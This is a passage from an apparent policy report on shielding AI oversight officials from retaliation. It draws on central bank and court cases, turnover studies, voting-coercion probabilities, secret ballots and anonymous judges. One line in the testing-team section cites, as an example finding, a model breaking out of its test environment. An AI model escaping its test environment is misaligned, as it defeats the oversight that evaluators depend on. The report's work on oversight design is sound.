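Cook's accuser was William Pulte, a Trump appointee who runs the agency that oversees the big mortgage companies. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had named two properties as her main residence to get better loan terms (Smith, 2026, *Supreme Court Cooked Trump's Efforts to Remove Fed Board Member Lisa Cook*). Pulte sent prosecutors a referral on 15 August 2025 and published his letter five days later. Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates for months, called on her to resign at once and had announced her dismissal by 25 August.

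This looks like retaliation under the working test from the first section. The measure was aimed at one person, it came during a dispute over her institution's decisions, and she had no hearing. As for proportion, ProPublica reported in September 2025 that three members of Trump's own cabinet had also called more than one home a primary residence on mortgage papers. That does not clear Cook, though her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, told the White House that "an inadvertent oversight is not fraudulent or criminal" (Roland, 2026, *Lawyer for US Fed's Cook says allegations against her 'untried and unproven'*). No court has ruled on the facts, and prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October 2026.

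The Supreme Court's ruling allowed for a second attempt to remove Cook with proper notice, and the administration began one in August. *To fire Cook from the Fed, Trump looks to channel Taft* (Campbell, 2026) noted that only one earlier president had completed a for-cause removal, about a century ago. On 9 October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there is cause. Its three members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, and two other Trump appointees. Hassett had already said that the President had cause to fire Cook, as Lowell pointed out in a letter quoted in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026). Lowell also objected to "unspecified additional allegations".

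In mid-November Cook refused to take part. The committee had warned her that it might draw "adverse inferences" from her absence, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Lowell said Cook would reconsider if the White House changed the panel and gave her time to study the evidence. The hearing is now set for 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). Cook remains a governor. If the committee recommends removal and Trump acts on it, the courts will probably have to decide whether an alleged misstatement on a private loan makes someone unfit to set interest rates, a question they avoided in June.

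In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then the chair of the Federal Reserve, disclosed that the Justice Department had served grand jury subpoenas on the bank. They concerned his Senate testimony about an office renovation whose cost had grown from $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion. Powell said the aim was to force faster cuts in interest rates. In March Judge James Boasberg agreed and threw the subpoenas out. He found that their main purpose was "to harass and pressure Powell" and that the government had offered "no evidence whatsoever" of a crime, according to CBS News' *Judge quashes subpoenas sent to Federal Reserve*. Boasberg later refused to revive them.

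Politics probably did as much as the court to end the inquiry. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, would not support a successor to Powell while it stayed open. Republicans held the relevant committee by only 12 votes to 10, so his vote alone could tie it and stall the nomination (Fortune, 2026). On 24 April Jeanine Pirro, the prosecutor in charge, closed the investigation but said she would "not hesitate" to restart it if the facts warranted (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Probe Into Powell and Fed Building Costs Dropped, Pirro Says*, 2026). The Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh as the new chair less than three weeks later.

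Pirro had left the building costs to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, its internal watchdog, who was already examining them at Powell's request. On 30 September the inspector general reported broad mismanagement of the project but no criminal violations, according to ABC News' *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement* (2026). The chair of the Federal Reserve appoints the inspector general, which is a weakness in any inquiry into a chair. Still, the public learned that the project had gone badly without any need to threaten Powell with prison.

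Powell served out his term as chair, but for-cause protection did little to help him, because a prosecutor does not need to remove an official to frighten her. Unlike Powell, few AI officials have a senator willing to hold up a nomination on their behalf.

Drafters can reduce the incentive to search for misconduct, but not eliminate it. They can limit the grounds for removal to serious misconduct clearly linked to the job. They can also require a thorough check of finances and past conduct before appointment, and bar removal for anything the official disclosed then. Conduct the official concealed could still justify removal. A stricter rule barring removal for any conduct before appointment would be simpler, but it would protect someone who had hidden a real fraud.

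### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

Cook's committee shows the weakness of letting the person who wants an official removed choose who decides the case. The main alternatives are a court, the legislature or the official's peers. Legislatures are slow and partisan, which makes removal difficult but not necessarily fair. Peers understand the work, but in a small institute they are also friends or rivals. A court is usually the best choice, and a court outside the country is better when the government controls judicial appointments.

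Under the statute of the ECB, an EU government may remove its central bank governor from office only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct, and he or the ECB can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the Bank of Latvia, on suspicion of soliciting a bribe. It released him on bail two days later but barred him from acting as governor.

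Latvia argued that a temporary ban imposed on the governor during a criminal investigation was not a dismissal. In February 2019 the Court of Justice (joined cases C-202/18 and C-238/18) held that it was, because governments could otherwise get around the rule by suspending governors. The court found that Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct to justify the ban, and annulled it without deciding whether the governor was guilty. The annulment was unusual because the court normally declares that a state has broken EU law and leaves the state to put it right.

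Rimšēvičs went back to work and finished his term that December. Four years later a Riga court convicted him of bribery, which he denied, and sentenced him to six years in prison. The conviction does not make the 2019 ruling wrong, because a government that has evidence can be required to present it, and Latvia had not presented it. But the case shows a drawback of strong protection, because for most of a year a man later convicted of corruption ran the central bank of a country with serious money-laundering problems.

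A suspected official can hand over some of her duties instead of being suspended. While the Latvian case was pending, the court's president ordered Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name an alternate to take his seat on the ECB's Governing Council. An AI body could similarly keep a suspected official in post on full pay while a deputy, chosen before any dispute arose, takes over the files the allegation concerns. An official accused of taking money from one developer would not need to stop working on the others.

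Governments can also remove people through a general rule, without naming anyone. In April 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, including for those already serving, which affected 27 of the 72 judges. Those who wanted to stay had to ask the country's president, who could refuse without giving reasons or facing court review. Poland said it was bringing judges into line with the general retirement age, but the Court of Justice rejected that explanation in June 2019 (C-619/18). It held that exceptions to judges' protection from removal are allowed only if they have a legitimate aim and are proportionate. The president's discretion over who stayed made Poland's stated aim especially hard to believe.

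By then the judges were back at work, because the court had issued an interim order in October 2018 and Poland had changed the law within weeks. Hungary's data protection commissioner did not get his post back. The government abolished his office at the start of 2012, nearly three years before his six-year term was due to end, and replaced it with a new authority. The Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 (C-288/12) that this broke EU law. A regulator who wins two years after her removal may receive an apology, but someone else will already have taken over her cases.

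The American cases differ in the same way. Cook has voted on interest rates throughout her lawsuit because the lower court's order kept her in office. The Supreme Court let Trump remove Slaughter while her case continued, so she would have been out of office for months even if she had won. In AI testing, where a model may be on the market within weeks, the rule on whether an official stays in office during the case could easily matter more than the final judgment. EU judges and central bank governors can rely on their own treaty provisions for this, and the Hungarian commissioner relied on data protection law. None of these rules automatically covers someone who supervises AI.

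### Jobs after office

Many regulators must wait before they can work for a company they supervised, because an official who hopes for a job at a developer next year may go easy on it now. The restriction also means she loses more if the government forces her out, since she cannot earn a living in her own field.

Restrictions on later employment can add to the harm of being forced out. Under American law, a Federal Reserve governor may not work for a bank in the Federal Reserve System for two years after leaving, unless she has served her full term. The exemption sensibly rewards people who stay. But a governor who resigns early under pressure loses her post and also faces the restriction, as would one whom a president removed on a pretext.

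An expert who has not worked with current AI models for two years may find that her skills are out of date. An unpaid ban would also discourage good candidates, who can earn far more in industry. It would be fairer for the state to pay her during the waiting period and let her do research or teach. A right to return to a permanent civil service post would also help, particularly if everyone must leave after a single term. It would not help someone whom developers quietly refuse to hire for the rest of her career.

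### What the turnover record adds

Legal protection is only useful if governments obey it, and economists have spent decades comparing central bank laws with what happens in practice. In their classic study, *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the laws of 72 countries on the governor's term, the rules for dismissal and other features, and counted how often governors left. Between 1950 and 1989, Iceland changed its governor about 0.03 times a year, or once in 33 years. Argentina did so 0.93 times a year, so its governors lasted about thirteen months on average.

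Among industrial countries, those with more legally independent central banks had lower inflation. Among developing countries, the score for legal independence did not usefully predict inflation, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed often. This is probably because written rules constrain governments only where courts and politicians take them seriously. The legal score combines rules on tenure with many others, such as limits on lending to the government, so even the result for industrial countries does not show that secure terms alone keep inflation low.

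Later work weakened the case for turnover as a measure. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan collected data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 onwards for *When is a Central Bank Governor Replaced?* (2010), and found that governors were more likely to lose their posts around elections, during political instability and when inflation was high. If governors lose their jobs because of high inflation, turnover may be a result of inflation as well as a cause of it. Some of those dismissals may have been deserved. In an earlier study of developing countries, Sturm and de Haan had found that the link between turnover and inflation depended on a few countries with extremely high inflation.

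Low turnover is ambiguous as well, because a governor who does whatever the minister wants may stay for decades. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) therefore looked for pressure directly, using analysts' regular country reports on 118 central banks since 2010. It found that about one in ten banks faced political pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen policy, and that banks with strong legal independence faced it too. These reports miss pressure that stays private, so the true share is probably higher.

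For someone reviewing an AI oversight body, the statute is a fair guide to how secure the post is if the country's government usually obeys its courts. Where the government doesn't, the record of departures is a better guide. A five-year term implies about 0.2 changes a year, so three heads leaving in four years would be a warning sign. But in a single young institution, all three might have left for better-paid jobs in industry. The reviewer should find out how much of each term was left, whether the government had just changed, what the person had recently signed, and who proposed that they leave. Cukierman and Webb made a similar check on a larger scale in 1995 by counting how many central bank governors left within six months of a change of government. An AI body could also count departures within six months of a finding that a developer or minister disliked, and publish that count each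 year.

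## Deciding as a group

Secure terms make an official harder to dismiss, but they do not protect her from a lawsuit, a visa ban or a campaign of threats. Deciding as a group makes a threat against any one member less useful. On a board of five, someone trying to force a different result needs three members to vote his way. If the board rules four to one against him, he cannot show that any single member caused the result, because it would have been the same without that member's vote.

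Having several deciders and keeping their votes secret are separate protections, though people often confuse them. Having several deciders makes a decision harder to change beforehand, while secrecy protects them afterwards, when someone may be choosing whom to punish. The US Supreme Court has nine deciders but publishes how each of them voted. A single director can leave her name off a report, but everyone knows who approved it. Having colleagues is little help to an official whose vote is public. The United States, for example, has sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court for votes they cast on panels.

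### How much a majority helps

Suppose that each member of a board of five yields to a threat with probability *q*, independently of the others. The coercer gets his way if at least three yield, and the chance of that is

*10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵*

If *q* is 0.2, a single head yields 20 percent of the time and the board about 5.8 percent. Small changes to the arrangement can remove most of that gain, or all of it:

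| Arrangement, if each member yields 20% of the time | Chance that the coercer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Single head | 20% |
| Majority of three | 10% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% |
| Majority of five, one member already on his side | 18% |
| Majority of five, two members already on his side | 49% |
| Majority of five, two members always follow the chair | 20% |
| Majority of five, one threat moves everyone together | 20% |
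| All five must agree before an unwelcome finding goes out | 67% |

With two allies in place, the coercer needs only one of the other three members, and the chance that at least one yields is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. A fair comparison with a single head has to include the chance that the same government filled that post too. If that chance is two in five, the single head would side with the government or yield 52 percent of the time. A board whose seats a government has partly filled is therefore about as weak as a single head, which is why staggered terms matter so much to a collegial body.

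Members may also yield together. A threat to abolish the body or to ban everyone who works there reaches all of them at once, and if they all respond in the same way, a group of five is no harder to sway than one person. A powerful chair has a similar effect, because someone who wants to sway the group can concentrate on the chair. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes how members of the committee that sets American interest rates persistently disagree but often present a united front, partly because the chair carries far more weight than the other members.

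A majority vote also amplifies its members' existing tendencies. If each of the five members yields 60 percent of the time, the board yields 68 percent of the time, so a single head would be better. Secure terms and legal protection have to bring *q* well below one half before a board helps.

Sharing a decision can also weaken a member's reasons to hold firm. The official in the earlier invented example faced an expected loss of €27,500 and would give up to €20,000 to decide on the merits. Suppose she instead sits on a board of five that votes in secret, and the retaliator picks one member at random to punish. Her expected loss falls to €5,500, but her vote changes the result only if the other four split evenly, which happens about 15 percent of the time when each yields with probability 0.2. If she cares only about the result, holding firm is now worth about €3,000 to her, so she yields.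 If half of the €20,000 reflects a sense of duty that does not depend on the result, holding firm is worth about €11,500, so she votes honestly. A board can strengthen that sense of duty by having each member write down her view and reasons, in confidence, before hearing the others.

### The judicial trilemma

International courts have tried several combinations of secret votes and secure terms. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, who interviewed 19 current and former judges at four of these courts, describe a "judicial trilemma". They argue that a court can fully have only two of independence, accountability and transparency. Independence means that judges are free to decide on the facts and the law. Accountability means that someone outside the court has a formal check on them, chiefly the power to refuse a second term. Transparency means that the public can identify each judge's position.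 A government that can see its judge's vote and refuse to reappoint her can punish her for that vote, so protecting independence requires hiding the votes or ending reappointment.

Judges on the Court of Justice of the EU serve six-year terms that their governments can renew. The court publishes no dissents, so outsiders do not learn who disagreed with a judgment or how many did. During the negotiations that created the court, the Belgian delegate objected unsuccessfully that renewable terms would leave judges at the mercy of ministers. The Dutch raised the idea of publishing dissents, but the negotiators did not adopt it.

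The European Court of Human Rights made the opposite choice. Its judges sign separate opinions, and since 2010 they have served a single term. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023) found in *Judicial independence and impartiality* that after the change judges wrote more separate opinions, and that more of these criticised the states that had appointed them. Judges can evidently disagree in public with their governments once those governments no longer control their reappointment. The International Court of Justice has both renewable terms and signed opinions, a combination that Dunoff and Pollack consider a threat to independence, although they do not claim that its judges have given in to pressure.

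Secret votes protect judges less than the trilemma implies. *Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2023) examined all 248 occasions up to 2019 on which a government could have replaced its judge at the EU court when a term expired. Governments kept the judge 73 percent of the time. They were more likely to replace a judge appointed by a government with different economic views. The median left–right distance between the appointing government and the current one was 0.17 where the judge stayed and 0.38 where she left. Governments could guess a judge's views from the politics of whoever had chosen her, without seeing her votes.

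This finding is bad news for judges who want a second term, but it does not show that secret votes fail to protect judges from retaliation. A judge who will lose her post because of who appointed her gains nothing by changing her secret vote. If replacement does not depend on decisions, *p* in the earlier model is zero and the judge can vote as she thinks right.

Hermansen and Naurin also found that governments use the information the EU court does publish. The court names the "reporting judge", who manages a case and drafts the judgment. Judges at the upper court who held this role in many important cases were more likely to keep their posts. The Strasbourg court publishes votes but keeps the reporting judge's identity secret to protect her. The person who prepares a decision may therefore need more protection than those who vote on it. In AI testing, the nearest equivalent to the reporting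 judge is the lead evaluator.

The WTO's Appellate Body kept individual members' opinions anonymous but named the three members who heard each appeal. With only three possible authors, anonymity did little to protect Seung Wha Chang, whom the United States held responsible for rulings it disliked.

Other critics doubt that court design matters as much as the trilemma suggests. According to *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, one contributor pointed to Colombia and Venezuela, where features meant to protect judges could fail against determined governments or criminals. He also cited Costa Rica and Argentina, where courts with strong accountability still gained some independence.

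The trilemma has a more serious gap for AI officials, because it covers only retaliators who control reappointment. Judges of the International Criminal Court serve single terms and their votes are public, much as in Strasbourg. Single terms protect them from their own governments, but the United States, which did not appoint them, could still punish them. An AI oversight body that expects pressure from abroad cannot rely on single terms to make public votes safe.

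### How the European Central Bank reports its debates

The ECB has a problem similar to the EU court's. The governors of the national central banks sit on its Governing Council and are supposed to decide for the whole euro area, but they owe their posts to national authorities. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, attributes the bank's secrecy about votes to a fear that governments would pressure their governors whenever a country's immediate interest conflicted with the euro area's.

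The European Central Bank (ECB) published no regular account of its Governing Council's debates until 2015. Mario Draghi, then the bank's president, backed publishing one but said it must leave out names to protect members from pressure at home, the news agency AP reported. The council normally discusses monetary policy every six weeks, and an account follows about four weeks later, according to the ECB's *Monetary policy accounts*. Each account reviews the economic data and the policy options, then summarises the discussion, including arguments for and against particular decisions. It does not report how members voted or attach names to their comments, according to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

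The secrecy is incomplete, since governors often reveal their views in speeches and interviews. But a government still cannot verify what its governor did in the meeting. She can tell the minister that she argued his case and lost, even if she did not. Secret ballots work the same way, because a threat is less useful to a coercer who cannot check whether his victim obeyed.

The American, British, Swedish and Mexican central banks all disclose individual votes. Some former officials want the ECB to do the same, arguing that disclosure would reduce leaks and conflicting statements, according to Central Banking's *Should the ECB disclose governing council members' votes?* Others reply that anonymity lets governors speak freely and makes agreement easier. One compromise would be to publish the number of votes on each side without names. An official who spoke to the news service MNI thought this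 reform more likely, but another warned that the media would eventually work out who voted which way. This would be much easier on a board of five, and a unanimous count would reveal every member's vote.

### When the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, shows how attributing remarks to people by name changes what they say. When every seat is full, 19 people take part in its discussions: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. Only twelve of them vote at any one time. At one time, the public could see who had dissented in a vote but not who had said what.

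Federal Reserve staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. Most of them learned in October 1993, after pressure from a congressman, that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later applied the same rule to new ones. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Members had neither planned nor expected the change, so researchers could compare how they spoke before and after it.

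*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested whether publication made members more reluctant to disagree. It used data from the deliberations, where members voice far more disagreement than they express in their votes, and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair after 1993.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to measure what members said from 1989 to 1997, about four years on each side of the change. To avoid mistaking new members for new behaviour, they followed the 19 people who were serving when it happened. In the discussion of what to do about interest rates, the average member's contribution changed as follows:

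| Measure | Change after November 1993 |
|---|---|
| Words spoken | +30% |
| Separate statements | −16% |
| Questions asked | −29% |
| Numbers cited | +45% |

Members gave longer, more technical speeches and interrupted each other less. Publicity may not explain all of this, because the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interjections, and economic conditions also changed. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience in the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more.

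After the move to publication, less experienced members spoke up less often in the policy discussion, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language relative to their colleagues. In the earlier discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, they cited more data and covered more topics. They also gained influence, in that other members, particularly Greenspan, tended to take up the subjects they had raised. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. They also found no clear change in the average member's tendency to dissent, which weakens the case that publication suppressed dissent across the whole committee.

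Calomiris (2020) reports that governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013. Only four of those dissents came after 1993, while regional presidents dissented 72 times in that later period. Both groups faced the same rule on transcripts, so publication alone cannot explain why the governors almost stopped dissenting. They work in the same building as the chair, and Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each of them before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Calomiris argues that members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. If so, a detailed public record can omit the most important part of the debate.

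Committee members mostly had reputations and future jobs at stake, and even a five-year delay did not stop them from changing how they spoke. An AI official who risks a visa ban or a frozen bank account would probably react more strongly. Publicity also makes people prepare more carefully, and a designer should try to keep that benefit. An internal reviewer who reads each evaluator's signed analysis could provide some of that discipline without exposing anyone to outsiders.

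### The costs and how to reduce them

Groups decide slowly. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, but an AI oversight body may have a month or less with a model before its release. One official could have the power to impose a temporary hold, which the board must confirm or lift within days. Someone could still intimidate that official, but would gain less by it if the board could also act without her.

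Secret votes protect members from retaliation, but they also hide who was responsible for a decision. If a board clears a model that later helps someone carry out an attack, the public will want to know who ignored the warning signs. The board can answer for the mistake as a body and publish its full reasons, while a sealed record of votes lets a court or auditor investigate suspected bribery or negligence. Confidential records can still become public, however. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee spoke for years believing that no verbatim record survived, and then the Federal Reserve published their words. A promise of confidentiality therefore needs a legal basis that sets out who may open the record and for what reasons, though a foreign court or legislature that obtains a copy may not respect those limits.

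Presenting judgments as unanimous also hides useful disagreement. Readers of a safety report should know if some reviewers thought the tests had missed a serious danger. The body could publish the minority's argument without names or a vote count, as the ECB does with competing views on interest rates. This protects dissenters less well when only one person on the team is known for holding that view.

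The Bank of England has tried to protect free discussion by publishing transcripts only of the meeting at which members decide, and only after eight years. Kevin Warsh, now chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's practice in 2014. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Ellen Meade, who wrote the 2008 study with Stasavage, expects him to seek more open debate at the Federal Reserve too. An AI body could similarly leave exploratory discussion off the record and carefully document the final decision.

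### What a testing team can borrow

Institutional authorship is the easiest measure for a testing team to adopt. The body issues a report as its own work, without naming a lead author. A senior official presents the results and answers questions, and letters to the developer come from a shared address. These steps are meant to direct complaints to the institution. The protection is modest, since developers usually know whom they have dealt with.

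If three evaluators must all sign a critical report before it goes out, a coercer can block it by frightening only one of them. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of giving in, he succeeds 49 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if two signatures are enough. A team should therefore let a majority release a report and keep any objections in the internal file. Everyone who worked on the report can still share responsibility for the published version.

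Factual questions, such as whether a model broke out of its test environment, should be settled by a second test rather than a vote. Two evaluators can run the same tasks separately and lock their results before comparing them, so that anyone who wants to suppress a finding has to influence both. A board can then vote on whether the results meet a published standard of danger, since that decision involves more judgement.

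All of this assumes that enough members of the team understand the work. If a board of five relies on one specialist to tell it whether a model can help design a pathogen, a coercer needs to frighten only her. Her four colleagues cannot check her analysis, so they will not notice if she softens it, and their signatures may make the report look better supported than it is.

A second specialist makes coercion much harder, provided that either specialist can take a concern to the board alone. The coercer then has to silence both, which happens 4 percent of the time if each yields independently with probability 0.2. If both must agree before the board hears anything, he succeeds 36 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent when there is only one specialist. A small institute could borrow the second person from a partner abroad, who answers to a different government and is less likely to face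 the same threat. It could also keep complete logs of every test so that someone else can repeat the analysis later. If it can do neither, the specialist is in practice a single decider and needs the same personal protections as a single head.

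## Withholding officials' names

No one can punish an official personally without knowing who she is. Secret votes hide how each board member voted, and some institutions also hide who worked on a case. Hiding an official's name protects her from only some threats, because her employer always knows it and the firm she inspects has usually met her. In the earlier invented example of an official weighing five threats, hiding her name would mainly reduce the risks of a visa ban and harassment, which together account for €7,000 of her expected loss of €27,500.

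### How much to hide

An institution can withhold anything from an official's street address to the identity of the person who decides the case. The more it hides, the more the affected firm loses:

| What is hidden | Who still knows the official's name | What the affected firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Home address | Everyone | Almost nothing |
| Names of junior staff | Colleagues, managers and the firm's own contacts | The chance to check junior staff for conflicts of interest |
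| Author of a report | Colleagues, and often the firm's staff who worked with her | The chance to question her expertise or impartiality |
| Person who decides the case | A few people inside the institution | The chance to object to a biased decision-maker |

A firm can challenge a report's evidence without knowing who wrote it. If a model fails a safety test, the developer can ask for the logs and run the test again. A decision that rests on judgement, such as the size of a fine, is much harder to check this way, so the firm has good reason to ask whether the person who made it owns shares in a competitor.

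### Faceless judges in Colombia

Colombia tried the most extreme form of anonymity in the 1990s, after years of attacks on its judges. Some of the attackers were drug traffickers who wanted the government to cancel its extradition agreements with the United States (Nagle, 2000, *Colombia's Faceless Justice*). *Justice for Justice* documented 515 cases of violence against judges and lawyers from 1979 to 1991, of which 329 were murders or attempted murders (Bonilla Pardo, 1992, cited in Pahl, 1993, *Concealing Justices or Concealing Injustice*). About 1,600 of the country's 4,500 judges had received threats against themselves or their families.

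By the early 1990s, 82 anonymous judges were handling cases of drug trafficking, terrorism and kidnapping. They communicated in writing or from behind two-way mirrors with voice-distorting devices, and their rulings carried a number instead of a signature. Each court had a security chief, and armed escorts took the judges to and from work.

The evidence that this made judges safer is encouraging but thin. Pahl reports that threats fell by 80 percent, but the study behind that figure ended in 1991, the year the system took its final form, so it can have covered only the first months. Media Awareness Project's *Colombia's 'Faceless Judges' Fear Revenge As Names Go Public* reports that Colombia's chief prosecutor, Alfonso Gómez, said in 1999 that no faceless judge had been murdered since 1991. But he was defending his own system, and press reports from September 1992 described Myriam Rocío Vélez,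 whom gunmen killed in Medellín, as a faceless judge.

Even if no faceless judge had been killed, that would be weaker evidence for anonymity than it seems. According to the same story, 278 judges and magistrates were killed between 1979 and 1991, about 21 a year, or roughly 0.5 percent of all judges annually. At that rate, about three of 82 judges would have been murdered in eight years. The faceless judges took the most dangerous cases, so their true risk was probably higher. But the danger was falling for all judges. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Faceless' Justice in Drug War Faces Scrutiny in Colombia* noted that murders of judges peaked in 1989 and 1990 and fell sharply after Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, died in 1993.

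Anonymity also gave judges little protection from attackers who could look up their names or ask a colleague for them. Of the 240 attacks with a known perpetrator or cause, the 1992 study attributed 48 to state agents, including soldiers and police officers. Carlos Rodríguez Mejía, a human rights lawyer, told the Monitor that the secrecy did not work at all: "Everyone knows who the judges are."

Colombia's secret courts seriously harmed defendants, whatever safety they gave judges. Pahl estimates that the conviction rate rose from about 10 percent in ordinary courts to 70 percent in the secret ones. Part of that rise may have come from judges being less afraid to convict, but the courts also hid the names of witnesses and police informants. Defence lawyers could not question secret witnesses before or during the trial, and defendants had no right to a bail hearing. A conviction could not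 rest on a single secret witness, but this was a weak safeguard when the state was paying several of them. Pahl also reports that the authorities used these courts to punish legitimate political protesters as terrorists, and concludes that Colombia should abandon the courts.

Colombia introduced courts with anonymous judges as an emergency measure and made them permanent in 1991. In 1996, Congress decided to let the system lapse in 1999, which left 57 jurists to work without anonymity. The government did not plan to reveal which cases each had handled, but the jurists expected criminals to find out more easily. An official may need her name kept secret even after her employer no longer requires her work.

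### Why the Inter-American Court condemned Peru

Peru's President Alberto Fujimori shut down Congress and the courts in April 1992. He then created civilian and military faceless courts for terrorism and treason cases, according to a summary by NCJRS (1995), the US government's criminal justice library. Peru's government justified them as a temporary emergency measure, but Human Rights Watch's *Peru* (1995) rejected that justification.

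The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Castillo Petruzzi et al. Case* (1999) describes how Peruvian military courts with anonymous, or "faceless", judges sentenced four Chileans to life imprisonment for treason. The trial took place on a military base closed to the public. Peruvian law gave defence lawyers twelve hours with the case file, but they saw it only briefly on 6 January 1994, and an air force court convicted three of the defendants the next day. The lawyers never had a chance to cross-examine the police who had investigated the case. Lower courts had dismissed the case against the fourth defendant for lack of jurisdiction, but the highest military court convicted him on new evidence that his lawyer had not seen.

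The Inter-American Court first objected that a military court could not try these civilians impartially, since the armed forces were fighting the groups to which the defendants allegedly belonged. The judges' anonymity made this worse, because defendants could not assess the competence of judges they could not identify. Peruvian law also prevented these judges from stepping aside because of a conflict of interest, so a judge with a personal grudge could have heard the case without anyone outside the court finding out.

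The court ordered a new trial. The first trial had so many other flaws that the judgment is poor evidence of how the court would treat hidden names in an otherwise fair process. But the court's point about recusal applies to any regulator. If the affected party cannot object to a biased decision-maker, someone else must be able to object on its behalf.

Peru had already ended the system in October 1997. Amnesty International's *Peru* (1997) called this "only one step towards fair trials in terrorism cases". A commission set up in 1996 led to pardons for about 500 people whom the authorities had accused or convicted of terrorism without good evidence. Anonymity made it harder to find out which judges kept making these errors, though it did not cause all of them.

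Mexico revived the idea in a constitutional amendment of September 2024, which lets the body that runs the courts hide judges' identities in organised crime cases. The same amendment requires judges to stand for election, and in June 2025 candidates campaigned under their own names. A criminal group trying to identify a judge can therefore start from the public list of winners, which may be very short in a district with few criminal judges.

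### Hiding only the home address

American address-privacy laws hide much less. In July 2020 a lawyer who had once argued a case before Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, came to her home posing as a delivery driver. He killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. He had compiled a file on Salas that included her address.

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law four months later. It allows judges, prosecutors and police officers to demand that a company or website remove their home addresses and private telephone numbers within ten business days. A 2023 amendment set damages of at least $1,000 for each violation and let officials transfer their claims to someone else. The federal Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act of 2022 gives federal judges and their close relatives similar rights and sets a 72-hour deadline. The federal act exempts news and commentary on matters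 of public concern.

These laws barely reduce accountability. Litigants still know who their judge is, and can read her rulings and ask her to step aside. But an official's address sometimes matters to the public. Charlie Kratovil, a journalist in New Brunswick, New Jersey, discovered that the city's police director lived about two hours' drive away and wanted to publish the exact address. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in June 2025, reasoning that he could make his point by reporting the town where the director lived, without giving the street and house number.

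Data brokers have brought a broader challenge. Atlas Data Privacy, which holds the claims of about 19,000 people, sued more than a hundred firms under the New Jersey law in 2024. At $1,000 per person, a firm that ignored every request could owe $19 million. The companies argued that the law violates the First Amendment by punishing them for publishing true information. A federal judge in New Jersey rejected that argument in November 2024, and the companies appealed. In August 2025 another federal judge struck down West Virginia's version, so officials elsewhere cannot assume that such a law will survive.

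It is unclear how much these laws reduce the danger. The US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, counted 224 serious threats against them in fiscal year 2021 and 457 in 2023. The federal act passed during that increase, but the totals are a poor test of a law about addresses, because an angry litigant can threaten a judge through her court without knowing where she lives. More worryingly, strangers had pizzas delivered to judges' homes in 2025, some of them ordered in Daniel Anderl's name, so they had evidently found the addresses despite the laws.

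### When Congress published the names

The European Commission withholds addresses and also restricts requests for documents about named people. It normally processes such a request only if the person is a commissioner, a senior manager or a public figure acting in a public role. Anyone who wants documents about other staff has to meet a stricter test under data protection law. Commission officials described this practice in January 2026 to the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

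The limits can be awkward. In the January case, which concerned the expenses of a trip to Israel by the Commission's coordinator on combating antisemitism, the Commission did not count the coordinator as senior management. The Commission is also inconsistent. In one case in which it had to redact a briefing, it removed names, job functions and any details that could identify junior staff, according to the European Ombudsman. In another, the Ombudsman found that it had released the names of staff who attended a meeting but withheld those of the outside representatives who had requested the meeting.

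Withholding names offered no protection when the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the Commission's emails from the companies that had received them. On 3 February 2026, the committee published thousands of the emails with a report of about 160 pages on what it regards as European censorship. The committee said in *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) that it had obtained the documents by subpoena and that they covered more than 100 closed-door meetings. The names and email addresses of Commission staff who enforced digital law were visible, as were the names of staff at civil society groups. The committee had removed company employees' names, as Josephine Ballon of HateAid told the European Parliament at the hearing that Jahangir covered. Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Privacy concerns after US report exposes EU officials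 and NGO staff* reports that at least one of the people named was reconsidering travel to the United States.

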